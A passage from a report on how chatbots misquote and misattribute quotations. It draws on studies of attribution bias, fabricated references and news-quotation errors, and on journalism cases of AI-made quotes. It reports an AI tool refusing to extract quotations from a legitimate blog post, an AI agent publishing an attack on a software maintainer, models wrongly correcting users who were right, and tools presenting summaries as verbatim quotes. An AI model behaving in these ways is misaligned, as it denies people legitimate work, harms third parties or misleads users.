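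| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 78.7% | 76.6% | 81.5% |

Models sometimes leave out an author's name that they could have supplied. GPT-5.1 named the novelist Alice Walker when asked who wrote one of her lines, but not when asked about the line's context. It did name a similarly famous author in the same situation. Berman and colleagues don't claim that a model should always name the author, and someone who asks about context may not care who wrote the line. But it's hard to see why the author's race or gender should affect whether the model names them.

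The researchers searched the web for 3,188 of the quotations, pairing each author's name with the exact line, and found similar numbers of results for all four groups. This suggests that the web does not attach white men's names to their words more reliably. Guessing may explain part of the gap in accuracy. The original corpus is 82% white and 64% male, and if the models' training data has a similar skew, a model that guesses from how a line sounds will tend to name white men, and so will be right more often when the author is one.

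The models did much better when the prompt included the quotation with its author, and nearly every direct answer was correct. Under the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author for fewer than 5% of the quotations in each group of the main set, but Llama 4 Maverick failed for 15.1% of the quotations by white men and 25.6% of those by Black women. Adding "mentioning the author if relevant" to the prompt brought all the models close to perfect when the author's name was supplied, but left large gaps between the groups when the models had to rely on memory.

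Radu and Rocher worry that careless scholarly citation takes credit from people who already get less of it. Their concern therefore seems to apply to quotations too. When a user asks a chatbot for an anonymous-sounding line, the chatbot is more likely to leave out the author's name if the author is a Black woman.

### Mistakes that everyone repeats

A model can also give a wrong attribution because it learned its training text well. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is highly probable in the text a model learned from. The paper contrasts this with a failure to learn, such as GPT-3 answering 14,812 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123 (the answer is 152,643). Better training should fix that sort of mistake, but a model that imitates the web more closely is more likely to repeat a popular falsehood, because many people have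 written it.

To test this, the researchers wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass.

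Those scores are old, and developers no longer rely on imitation alone to make a model truthful. But popular misattributions fit the definition almost exactly. The small model that credited George Washington with "I cannot tell a lie" was repeating what many people have written, and a model that credits Gandhi with the slogan about change does the same.

Corrections are on the web too, and a large model has probably learned both the error and the correction. Which one it gives may depend on how the question is worded. "Did Gandhi really say this?" sounds like the start of a fact-check, while "What's the Gandhi line about change?" sounds like a request for a quotation to put on a poster. If so, the model is least likely to correct people who don't suspect an error, and they need the correction most.

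### Declining in the right places

The probability a model assigns to a passage gives some indication of whether it remembers the wording. In the book experiments, memorized passages had probabilities of at least 0.1%, while passages from an unseen novel were below one in a quadrillion. In principle, a developer could calculate this probability for a quotation before letting the model put it in quotation marks.

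The check would be less reliable for short lines. If a model gives each token a 90% probability, it has a 21% chance of producing a 15-token sentence exactly, so predictable phrasing could be mistaken for memorized text. A high probability also shows only that the words are common in the training text, not who said them. "Be the change you wish to see in the world" would presumably pass easily with Gandhi's name attached, although there is no known record of him saying it.

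Scientific references show more clearly what models do when they don't know something, because the details have to be exact. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses classified, 55.4% named papers that don't seem to exist. Yet 24 of the 26 models declined to answer less than 3% of the time, and most of those never declined. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" may be part of the reason.

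Claude Opus 4.8 was the main exception and declined 52.1% of the time. As a result, only 10.2% of all its responses were fabricated references, the lowest figure for any model. But 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that hardly ever declined. If Opus 4.8 had mostly declined when it would have been wrong, its remaining references should have been more accurate. The comparison only suggests that a model that declines often doesn't necessarily do so when it would otherwise be wrong, because the two models may remember different papers and the researchers didn't sample every model equally.

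Models were also bad at identifying which part of an answer was unsound. When they named a real paper with a working identifier, they gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but the correct list of authors only 51.7% of the time. They typically got the first author right and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, but Opus listed the authors correctly for 78.7% of them and Sonnet for 28.7%. Similarly, a chatbot might name the right speaker and speech but make up the sentence, and the correct details would make the rest look trustworthy. This is a good reason to state doubts about the wording, the speaker and the source separately.

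Most of the invented references were new. Fifty of the passages had appeared in print with a fabricated reference, but models rarely repeated it. A fake reference in one article has had few chances to spread, whereas the Gandhi slogan has had millions. When someone checks a chatbot's quotation, a search will probably find nothing if the quotation is invented, but it will find thousands of pages that seem to confirm a popular misattribution.

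### Correcting a user who is right

People with a half-remembered quotation often have part of it right, so a model must also be able to recognize when to leave the user's version alone. In July 2026, the blogger shubhamg tested this in *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, mainly with one question about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. In it, Jerry takes a lie detector test because he won't admit to a police officer he is dating that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, a habitual liar, refuses to coach him and says only, "It's not a lie if you believe it."

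The blogger asked some models directly who takes the test. Another version used a message full of typos that correctly named Jerry as the one embarrassed about the show. The table gives the results for five Anthropic models without web search.

| Model | Wrong when asked directly | Wrongly corrected the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
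| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36 (always declined) | 0 of 36 |

Opus 4.8 almost always had the fact right when asked directly, but 63% of the time it wrongly told the user that the character was George. Sonnet 4.6 never answered the direct question correctly, and it accepted the correct version only because the user had supplied it. Haiku 4.5 did best among the models that didn't know the fact, because it said it didn't know. Accuracy on direct questions, which is what most tests measure, is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat someone's imperfect memory.

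Models also misattributed the famous line. When a model put George in the chair, it had to have someone else give the advice, and across the tests the line went to Jerry, Kramer, Elaine and, once, Jerry's mother. Even answers that had the main fact right sometimes gave the line to the wrong character.

The blogger thinks models defend whichever version of a memory comes most easily, and for a story about lying, that is the version with George. The riddle experiment fits this explanation. Fascendini and colleagues also changed a few words in each riddle so that the plain answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the originals but only 35% of the altered riddles, and its wrong answers were often clever ones that the new wording didn't need. Across the models, better memory of a riddle went with worse performance on its altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 86% of the altered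 riddles, so a strong memory of the original doesn't have to lead to a wrong answer. But someone who asks about a little-known remark that resembles a famous one may well get an answer about the famous one.

shubhamg found no cases in which a model swapped the roles of real people. Some true statements about them met with unreasonable doubt instead. One model stated a documented finding about the *Empress of Ireland* shipwreck plainly when asked, then disputed the same finding all five times the user stated it first. For quotations, the equivalent would be telling a user who has Swift's line right that its authorship is uncertain.

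This is one person's study and is weak evidence on its own. The most striking results come from a single question about fiction, the systematic tests covered only Anthropic's models, and Claude models did most of the grading. An automatic grader had earlier produced about ten false findings, which the blogger caught by reading the answers. Wrong corrections fell from 19 in 30 with Opus 4.8 to 2 in 30 with Opus 5, a drop too large to be luck, but it may not hold for other questions.

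The blogger also gave the models a search tool and recorded whether they used it. Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know the answer, always searched. Opus 4.8 searched at most 17% of the time under any setting, and 18 of the 45 answers it gave from memory were wrong. Opus 5 searched every time when it had a large reasoning budget, but only 17% of the time once the blogger added the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app. Whether a chatbot looks up a doubtful line may therefore depend as much on its instructions as on how well it judges its own memory.

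## Whether having the source in hand prevents misquotation

Under the strict view, a chatbot that searches before it answers should mostly avoid misquotation, because it can copy the words from the text in front of it. Two large tests of this seem at first to give conflicting results. Journalists who checked chatbots' answers about the news found serious problems in about one in eight of the answers that quoted anyone. Researchers who gave newer models passages from medical guidelines found that the best ones copied almost every quotation correctly.

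### Quoting the news

The first test is the study behind the BBC and EBU toolkit. The EBU and BBC based 30 questions on their audiences' searches, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", and asked them of the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, collected the answers between May 24 and June 10, 2025.

The chatbots had a good chance of finding the right article. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block chatbots from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The organizers also did not choose questions to provoke errors.

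The 271 journalists who rated the answers did not know which chatbot had written them. They checked whether the words in each direct quotation matched the cited source and whether the chatbot had named the right speaker. A problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 1,053 contained direct quotations.

| Chatbot | Answers with quotations | Significant problems | Minor problems | No problems |
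|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 55% |

(In the remaining answers, the journalists chose "don't know".)

The headline figure of 12% excludes minor problems. If exact words are required, those count too, and about 40% of the answers fell short. Both figures are shares of answers rather than quotations, so an answer with five good quotations and one bad one counts the same as an answer whose only quotation is invented.

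In 87 of the 128 answers with significant problems, a faulty quotation cited the rating journalist's own broadcaster as its source, so the journalist was well placed to find the original.

The Birmingham strike answer shows what could go wrong. Besides the two quotations it invented, Perplexity cited a BBC article for a third, from Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union. The article did quote her, in different words:

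| In the BBC article | In Perplexity's answer |
|---|---|
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "of up to £8,000" | "of up to £8,000" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

Only the figure remains from the original wording. A model inventing the sentence would be unlikely to produce the same figure and order of ideas, so Perplexity probably had the article, or a summary of it, and reworded it. Without quotation marks, the result would be a tolerable paraphrase, although "drastic" is milder than "savage" and compensation is only one kind of mitigation.

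ChatGPT made the opposite mistake when it attributed to Zelensky his economy minister's description of the minerals deal as "balanced and fair". Models quoting from memory also do better with famous names, and a president is a more likely speaker than an economy minister, but one example can't show that this caused the error.

Sometimes the linked source did not contain the quotation at all. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted one of the broadcaster's satirical programs as if it were serious, and changed the wording. The program's transcript has "c'était pas un « coucou nazi »" (roughly, "that was no Nazi hello"). Gemini put this into the present tense and tidier French, and added "non, non" at the end. The link beside the quotation led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper.

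A link is poor evidence that the model had the source in hand. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of all its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants, and it also misquoted the most. But Perplexity had serious problems with quotations more than twice as often as Copilot, even though its sourcing was about as good.

Access to search also didn't stop Gemini from correcting people who were right. Two NASA astronauts had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they hadn't been and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a similar answer, with no sources.

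A model has to find the right page before it can quote from it, and the AI search tools of early 2025 were bad at this. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight such tools. The testers pasted in excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong, even though the testers had picked excerpts that an ordinary Google search would trace within its first three results. A half-remembered quotation is harder to trace because some of the words to search for are wrong. Today's tools very likely do better, but a model told to look up a quotation can still fail to find it.

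### Copying from a supplied text

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, compared 14 models without having them search for sources. They had a model write 222 questions that could be answered from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A program fetched the relevant sections once, so all the models worked from the same text. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences and follow every claim with a short quotation, copied word for word from the section that supported it.

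The researchers checked the quotations by string matching, using a program that searched the source for the same sequence of characters. The program ignored differences in formatting, such as capital letters and curly quotation marks, and accepted an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation if the parts on either side appeared in the section in the right order.

Suppose a council report reads, "The bridge will not open to trucks before the first snow." The program would reject "The bridge won't open to trucks before winter", which means about the same thing, but accept "The bridge will … open to trucks before the first snow", whose ellipsis reverses the meaning. Ellipses were rare in the test, so this flaw can't have affected the results much, but a developer who used the method for news quotations would need to fix it.

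The table shows six of the 14 models. A "claim" is a sentence that states something a reader could check.

| Model | Quotations that passed the check | Claims with a passing quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
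| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Claude Opus 5 produced 1,065 quotations, and all of them passed. About 99.5% matched the guideline character for character, and the rest differed only in formatting. Eleven of the 14 models attached a verbatim quotation to more than 90% of their claims.

This is the best available evidence for the strict view's remedy. A strong current model that has the text and instructions to copy from it hardly ever gets the words wrong. Software that pastes in the passage directly could presumably remove most of the remaining errors.

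The three exceptions, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-4.7 Flash, were all small models. Nearly a third of Haiku's 783 quotations failed the check, although it had the same sections and instructions as Opus. An exact quotation could also fail if the model gave the wrong section number, because the program searched only the section named. Even so, giving a small model the source doesn't guarantee an accurate quotation, and companies often choose small models for products that have to be cheap or fast.

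Zhang and colleagues describe their setup as close to a best case, since the answer was known to be in the guidelines. It was also an easier test than a rambling interview with three participants would be, because guidelines are formal written English and have no speakers, so a model can't credit the words to the wrong person.

### Exact words that don't prove the point

For the last column of the table, another model read each claim beside its quotations and judged whether the quotations alone established the whole claim. Two of the researchers labeled 70 examples by hand, and each agreed with the judging model about nine times in ten.

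Opus 5's 37.1% is the share of its claims that a reader could confirm in every detail from the quotations alone, not a misquotation rate. The quotations partly supported nearly all its other claims, and the judge found none that they contradicted.

In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The passage it quoted covers the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but doesn't mention 12 weeks. Of the 401 claims that their quotations didn't fully support, 347 were like this one and included a detail missing from the quotation. Another 40 were stronger than the quoted recommendation, as when "should" becomes "must".

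Most of the missing evidence was in the text Opus 5 had read. When a model searched the guideline sections for it, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Opus 5 had mostly quoted too little. It also packed a lot into its sentences, and longer claims had full support less often. Among the claims it backed with a quotation, 59% of those under 25 words had full support, compared with 28% of those with 35 words or more.

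Part of the problem was that the instructions called for a "short" passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, Opus 5's share rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, and its copying stayed almost as accurate. Some of that gain may be due to chance, since two repeat runs with the original instructions gave about 43%.

The same problem can occur in an answer about a famous saying. A chatbot could tell the speechwriter that Gandhi urged people to be the change they wished to see, and support this by quoting his words from 1913, "the tendencies in the world would also change". The quotation is genuine and would pass any string match. But it doesn't show that Gandhi used the slogan, and seeing his real words beneath the claim will probably make readers trust the claim more.

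A model that looks up every quotation can still misreport what people think, so it has to check both that the words appear in the source and that they support the sentence they accompany. The second check is harder and requires the same judgment as a faithful paraphrase.

### Why the two studies differ

Both sets of results can be right, because the studies differ in nearly every respect that matters:

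- **The text.** The news chatbots had to find their own pages on the open web, and nobody recorded what they had actually read. The clinical models all had the relevant sections in their input.
- **The models.** ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both now old. Most of the clinical models were much newer, and nearly all of them reasoned at length before answering.
- **The instructions.** Nobody told the news chatbots to quote, let alone to copy exactly. The clinical models had a page of rules about it.
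- **The check.** Journalists judged how misleading an error was, and they judged whole answers. The program judged single quotations and cared only about characters, so it would have passed "balanced and fair" under Zelensky's name.

Language probably mattered as well, since a chatbot that answers in Georgian or Czech has to translate any remark made in English.

Comparing the two studies can't show which of these differences had the largest effect, but the gap between Haiku and Opus on identical text shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. The news chatbots also showed some sign of improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in the first round, in December 2024, to 37% six months later. That measure covers much more than quotations, however, and the first round tested paid versions of some of the products.

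A good current chatbot with web search probably misquotes people less often than the free chatbots of 2025 did, but more often than Opus 5 did with a guideline in front of it. How much more often depends on whether it opens the article or relies on a search summary.

### How a paraphrase got into print at Ars Technica

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that contained false quotations. According to the reporter, the chatbot that produced them had the original text.

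The article was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting program. He had turned down a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act online by itself. A post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website, and he wrote about this on his blog. Ars Technica covered the story on Friday, February 13, and quoted him, citing the blog.

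Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up to his first post, that he hadn't written the quotations. One of them began, "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale." 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives another, that "the boundary between human intent and machine output" will become harder to trace. Both read like lines from a summary of his argument.

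Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had failed to open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and had made up something plausible instead. It was a sensible guess, and the news study has examples that would fit it. But Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the article's two authors, gave a different explanation in a statement that appears at length in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He was in bed with COVID and a fever that Friday, adding material from a new post by Shambaugh to a draft from the day before. In his telling, it went like this:

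1. He tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. He wanted it to pull word-for-word passages from the post and list them as references for his outline.
2. The tool refused. Shambaugh's post described harassment, and Edwards put the refusal down to content policy restrictions.
3. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.
4. In the course of that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which got into his notes.
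5. He didn't compare the notes with the blog before using them in the article.

Ars Technica took the article down the same day. In a note published on February 15, its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the lines "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". He wrote that direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said, and that the site allowed AI-generated material only if it was clearly labeled and used for demonstration. He had found no similar problems in the site's other recent work. Edwards took full responsibility and said that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had relied on him for accurate quotations.

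Ars Technica closed its readers' comment thread on February 27 and promised a guide to how it uses AI, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026). Harrison Dupré first reported the firing in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

Fisher described fabrication and Edwards described paraphrase, and both descriptions can be accurate. A sentence that condenses someone's blog post is a paraphrase, but putting quotation marks around it makes it a fabricated quotation, because the person never wrote those words.

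The case is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT can copy a text when asked. Edwards says he went to it to ask about the other tool's refusal, but he doesn't make clear whether he then asked for quotations or who added the quotation marks. Either ChatGPT added them and misquoted a text that was in its own input, or Edwards added them because he mistook an ordinary summary for extracts. If Edwards added them, a label such as "summary, not his exact words" might have prevented the mistake.

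The first tool's refusal was also partly to blame. Edwards had asked it to copy passages word for word from the original, as the strict view recommends. When it refused because of the post's subject, he went to a general chatbot and made a looser request. A model that refuses to extract quotations from an unpleasant but legitimate text can leave its user worse off.

Anyone could have caught the error by searching the post for a few of the quoted words. Aftermath points out that the post was only a couple of pages long. Edwards covered AI for a living and knew that chatbots make things up, but he skipped the check on a day when he was ill and in a hurry. Ordinary users are even less likely to check, which is a good reason to build the check into the tool.

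### What looking it up cannot settle

As with the Gandhi slogan, a model can copy a page exactly and still misquote someone if the page is wrong. Archived copies of the Ars Technica article still exist, and a chatbot that found one could reproduce the false quotations word for word, attribute them to Shambaugh, and link to a well-known publication. A reader could discover the error only by checking Shambaugh's own post.

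Sometimes a user can't easily trace a claim to its original source. In its answer about Musk, Gemini credited one claim to a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A user would have had to follow three steps and buy a subscription to find out who had made the claim.

A model may have no exact words to quote in the user's language if the speaker used a different one. If a German speaker asks what Mayor Brandt promised, a string match will reject any German answer, however good, because she spoke English. The model can give the English sentence and add its own translation, labeled as such. If a published translation exists, the model can quote it word for word, but it should name the translator, since another translator would have chosen different words.

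Speeches often exist in more than one version. Five copies of the Gettysburg Address survive in Abraham Lincoln's handwriting, and their wording differs slightly. The two earliest lack the words "under God", which reporters at the ceremony heard him say. A model could copy any of the five exactly, and a user with a different version would think it had misquoted Lincoln.

The difference between prepared and spoken remarks can matter more with politicians still in office. Suppose Mayor Brandt's staff release the text of a speech in advance, with the line "The bridge will open before the first snow." At the podium she says, "I hope the bridge will open before the first snow." A chatbot that relies on the advance text will quote a promise she never made aloud. It should write "according to her prepared remarks", and look for a recording if the user needs to know what she said.

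## How false quotations spread and whom they harm

A wrong quotation in a chatbot's answer reaches one person at first. If that person uses it in a speech, article or post, it reaches people who never saw the answer or any caveat that came with it. They may copy it too, and some of them will change it.

### How lines find famous names

People misattributed quotations long before chatbots existed. Garson O'Toole of Quote Investigator traces most of these mistakes to a few recurring causes, listed in MEL Magazine's *Shit Famous People Didn’t Actually Say*. The examples in the table are invented.

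| Cause | How the mistake happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Someone gets the credit because they knew the real author | Deputy Mayor Okafor makes a joke, and people remember it as Mayor Brandt's |
| Similar names | People confuse two names | A line by the poet Adam Brandt ends up under Ada Brandt's name |
| Historical fiction | People credit a film's dialogue to the person it portrays | A screenwriter gives the actress playing Brandt a good speech |
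| Capture | A famous person repeats an existing line | Brandt uses an old proverb, and people think she coined it |
| Host | A famous person attracts lines they had nothing to do with | Every joke about bridges becomes one of Brandt's |
| Concoction | Someone makes the line up, deliberately or by accident | A biographer invents a remark from Brandt's childhood |

People have misattributed the sentence "Well-behaved women seldom make history" to Marilyn Monroe. The historian Laurel Thatcher Ulrich wrote it in a journal in 1976, 14 years after Monroe died, and a 2002 book was the first to credit it to Monroe. O'Toole thinks the misattribution stuck because the sentence fitted what people believed about Monroe. The misattribution also changed the sentence's meaning. Ulrich was observing that the historical record had neglected ordinary women's lives, but from Monroe the sentence sounds like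 encouragement to misbehave.

People can also misattribute a saying to someone more famous than the well-known person who popularized it. Adlai Stevenson, who ran for president in 1952, popularized the saying that what counts is "the life in your years", which probably came from a 1947 book about aging. It could easily have become known as Stevenson's, but in 2017 the Republican National Committee posted it as Abraham Lincoln's.

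The wording of quotations often improves as people repeat them. A Narcotics Anonymous pamphlet from 1981 defines insanity as "repeating the same mistakes and expecting different results". The version people credit to Einstein uses "doing the same thing over and over again", which is more general and no longer sounds like advice about addiction. Sherlock Holmes never said "Elementary, my dear Watson", but he often used each half separately, and the line somebody made by joining them became better known than anything he does say.

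### Copies of copies

The Holmes example comes from *Memes Online*, in which Simmons, Adamic and Adar (2011) measured how quotations change on the internet. They chose text in quotation marks because it should change less than any other text. Their main data came from a nine-month crawl of blogs and news sites that began in August 2008. A program had sorted the quotations into about 71,600 groups of similar wording, containing about 310,000 distinct versions from 7.7 million posts and articles.

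The researchers distinguished two kinds of change to a quotation. *Reframing* means cutting words or adding more of the original, as when someone shortens Mayor Brandt's sentence to "before the first snow". *Alteration* means changing the words themselves, as in "before the first frost".

A misquotation of Barack Obama nearly replaced the original. When he accepted the Democratic nomination in August 2008, he said that his opponent John McCain talked of following bin Laden to the gates of hell but wouldn't even "follow him to the cave where he lives". The wording was wrong in 84% of the mentions, usually because "go to the cave" had replaced "follow him to the cave". The researchers infer that few of these writers had consulted the speech, and they suspect that live bloggers introduced the change. An advance copy of the speech containing "go" could also have been the source.

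The error did no harm, because the meaning is the same. But the wrong version appeared on five times as many web pages as the right one, so anyone who settled the wording by counting pages would have chosen the wrong version. A language model that had learned the line from those pages might have done the same.

Simmons and colleagues also tested whether the changes came from people copying one another. They collected 8,091 blog posts that discussed and linked directly to articles from a set of 125 *New York Times* stories. Quotations in these posts did not show the same patterns of variation, which supports the idea that changes build up as people copy from copies.

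Blogs were more likely than mainstream news sites to copy a quotation exactly. When they changed one, they were about 5% more likely to alter the words, whereas journalists more often cut the quotation or added to it. *Multi-Level Modeling of Quotation Families Morphogenesis* (2012) similarly distinguishes single-word changes from large cuts, and suggests that writers usually make the cuts on purpose, to draw attention to one part of the quotation.

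These studies are old, and people now paste most things instead of retyping them. Pasting should reduce small copying errors, but it also preserves any error in the chatbot's answer.

### What happens to a stated doubt

*Memes Online* gives an example of a message that lost its expression of doubt as it spread. A Twitter user announced a "street style shooting" in Oxford Circus, meaning a photo shoot for a clothing company and Diet Coke. Three minutes later another user wrote, "Shooting in progress in Oxford Circus? What?" Within minutes, people were retweeting and emailing the claim without the question marks, adding that everyone should stay safe. The correct information spread within half an hour.

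This is only one case, and it involved a rumor rather than a quotation. Still, whoever removed the question marks probably meant well and may not have noticed that the marks mattered.

A doubt about a quotation may be even easier to lose, because it normally appears outside the quotation marks. Someone who copies only the quoted line drops the doubt without editing anything. The blog data can't show how often this happens, because the crawler collected only the quoted words and the links.

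The scoring example from the case for quoting from memory shows how much depends on it. There, a right answer scored 4 if confident and 3 if hedged, no answer scored 2, a hedged mistake 1 and a confident mistake −6. Let *s* be the chance that the doubt reaches the final reader. A hedged mistake then scores 1 with probability *s* and −6 otherwise, which averages 7*s* − 6. If the remembered line is right with probability *p*, the hedged answer is worth:

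3*p* + (1 − *p*)(7*s* − 6)

Suppose the model is 80% likely to be right. A confident answer and no answer both score 2, and a hedged answer scores 1.2 + 1.4*s*, where *s* is the chance that the stated doubt reaches the final reader. Stating the doubt is the best choice only if *s* is above about 57%. These scores are invented, but they show why the same answer can be right for one user and wrong for another. *s* is close to 1 when someone is just curious who said a line, because the user is the final reader, and close to 0 when someone wants text for a poster.

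Three cases from 2026 show how AI-made quotations got past people whose job was to check them.

### A newsletter about journalism

Peter Vandermeersch had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis's Irish business. By early 2026 he was a Mediahuis fellow with a newsletter about journalism. According to *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026), *NRC* investigated him and found dozens of false quotations in 15 of 53 pieces. Seven of the people he had quoted told the newspaper they had never made the remarks.

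In a post called *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch explained that he had asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google notebook tool to summarize reports, then written from the summaries. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that in some cases they reflected his own interpretation.

Calling the quotations paraphrases would not have helped in at least one of Vandermeersch's pieces, because there was nothing to paraphrase. The piece quoted eight people from an issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) on the future of journalism. One of them replied in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that the experts did not appear in the project, and that the reporter who investigated couldn't find their remarks anywhere else. The writer cohosts the project's podcast but could find no record of having said anything about "immersive knowledge".

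A missing source caused a similar failure at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* that May. A journalist wanted an AI tool to summarize experts' remarks from an earlier *Berlingske* article, but the tool never received the article and made up the results. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism* that the newspaper deleted seven paragraphs.

Vandermeersch had repeatedly warned colleagues that language models invent quotations, and he wrote afterwards that the ones they produce are "irresistible". But he presented the remarks as genuine, so his readers had no warning. The journalist Menno van den Bos discovered the errors when he tried to verify some of the quotations and couldn't.

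Vandermeersch realized in late 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, but he did not correct them. Mediahuis suspended him, and Briefly's *Mediahuis suspends Peter Vandermeersch after former Irish boss admits misuse of AI* reports that several of his articles were removed from the *Irish Independent* website.

### A book about truth

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth, came out in May 2026. New York Times reporters checked parts of it and found more than half a dozen false or wrongly attributed quotations, which they described in *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Rosenbaum acknowledged "a handful" and said he had started his own investigation. The people he had quoted had different objections.

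| Person quoted | What was wrong | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | The quotation was invented | She "never said that", and it made her sound stuffy |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations were not in the book Rosenbaum cited | They also get her views wrong |
| Meredith Broussard, journalism professor | The words were real, but came from a 2023 radio interview and not from her book | She suspected an AI error or a misattribution |
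| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | The first part was real and the second was not | The idea fits his work, but he never used the phrase |

McIntyre's reply supports the case for paraphrase. He told the reporters that someone might say this about his work "without the quotation marks" and that he thought it would be all right, so the mistake was almost entirely in presenting the words as a direct quotation.

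Rosenbaum quoted Barrett, a psychologist of emotion, as saying that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth". Barrett replied that emotions are not reactions at all, and that she tends to avoid the word "truth" because it is complicated in science. Paraphrasing the quotation as "Barrett argues that emotions are more than reactions to truth" would misrepresent her just as badly. The claim sounds like something someone in her field might say, so a model could easily produce it and an editor could easily let it through.

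Rosenbaum disclosed in his acknowledgments that he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. But this disclosure covered the whole book, including the many accurate quotations, so it gave readers no reason to doubt Swisher's lines in particular. After the reporters contacted him, Rosenbaum took responsibility and promised to correct future editions, though the copies people already own will still contain the false quotations.

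### What Pierre Poilievre said

On April 14, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority after several Conservative members of Parliament joined his Liberal Party. The article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, denouncing the defectors. The newspaper replaced the quotation on May 1.

| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
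| Occasion | A speech in March | A speech in April |
| The defectors | "turncoats" | Any member who "switches parties" |
| What should happen | They "should resign their seats tonight" and run again | Constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out" |
| Who would act | The defectors | The voters |
| Other criticism | They may have no integrity left | Carney makes "dirty backroom Liberal deals" |

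A spokesperson told Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, that the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations from it, but these were the tool's summary of his comments.

The video link probably made things worse, because it suggested that the words came from a recording. The newspaper's readers could not have known that they were reading a summary. The published statement doesn't mention whether the tool gave the reporter any warning, but a label reading "summary, not his words" would have contradicted the way the tool presented the words.

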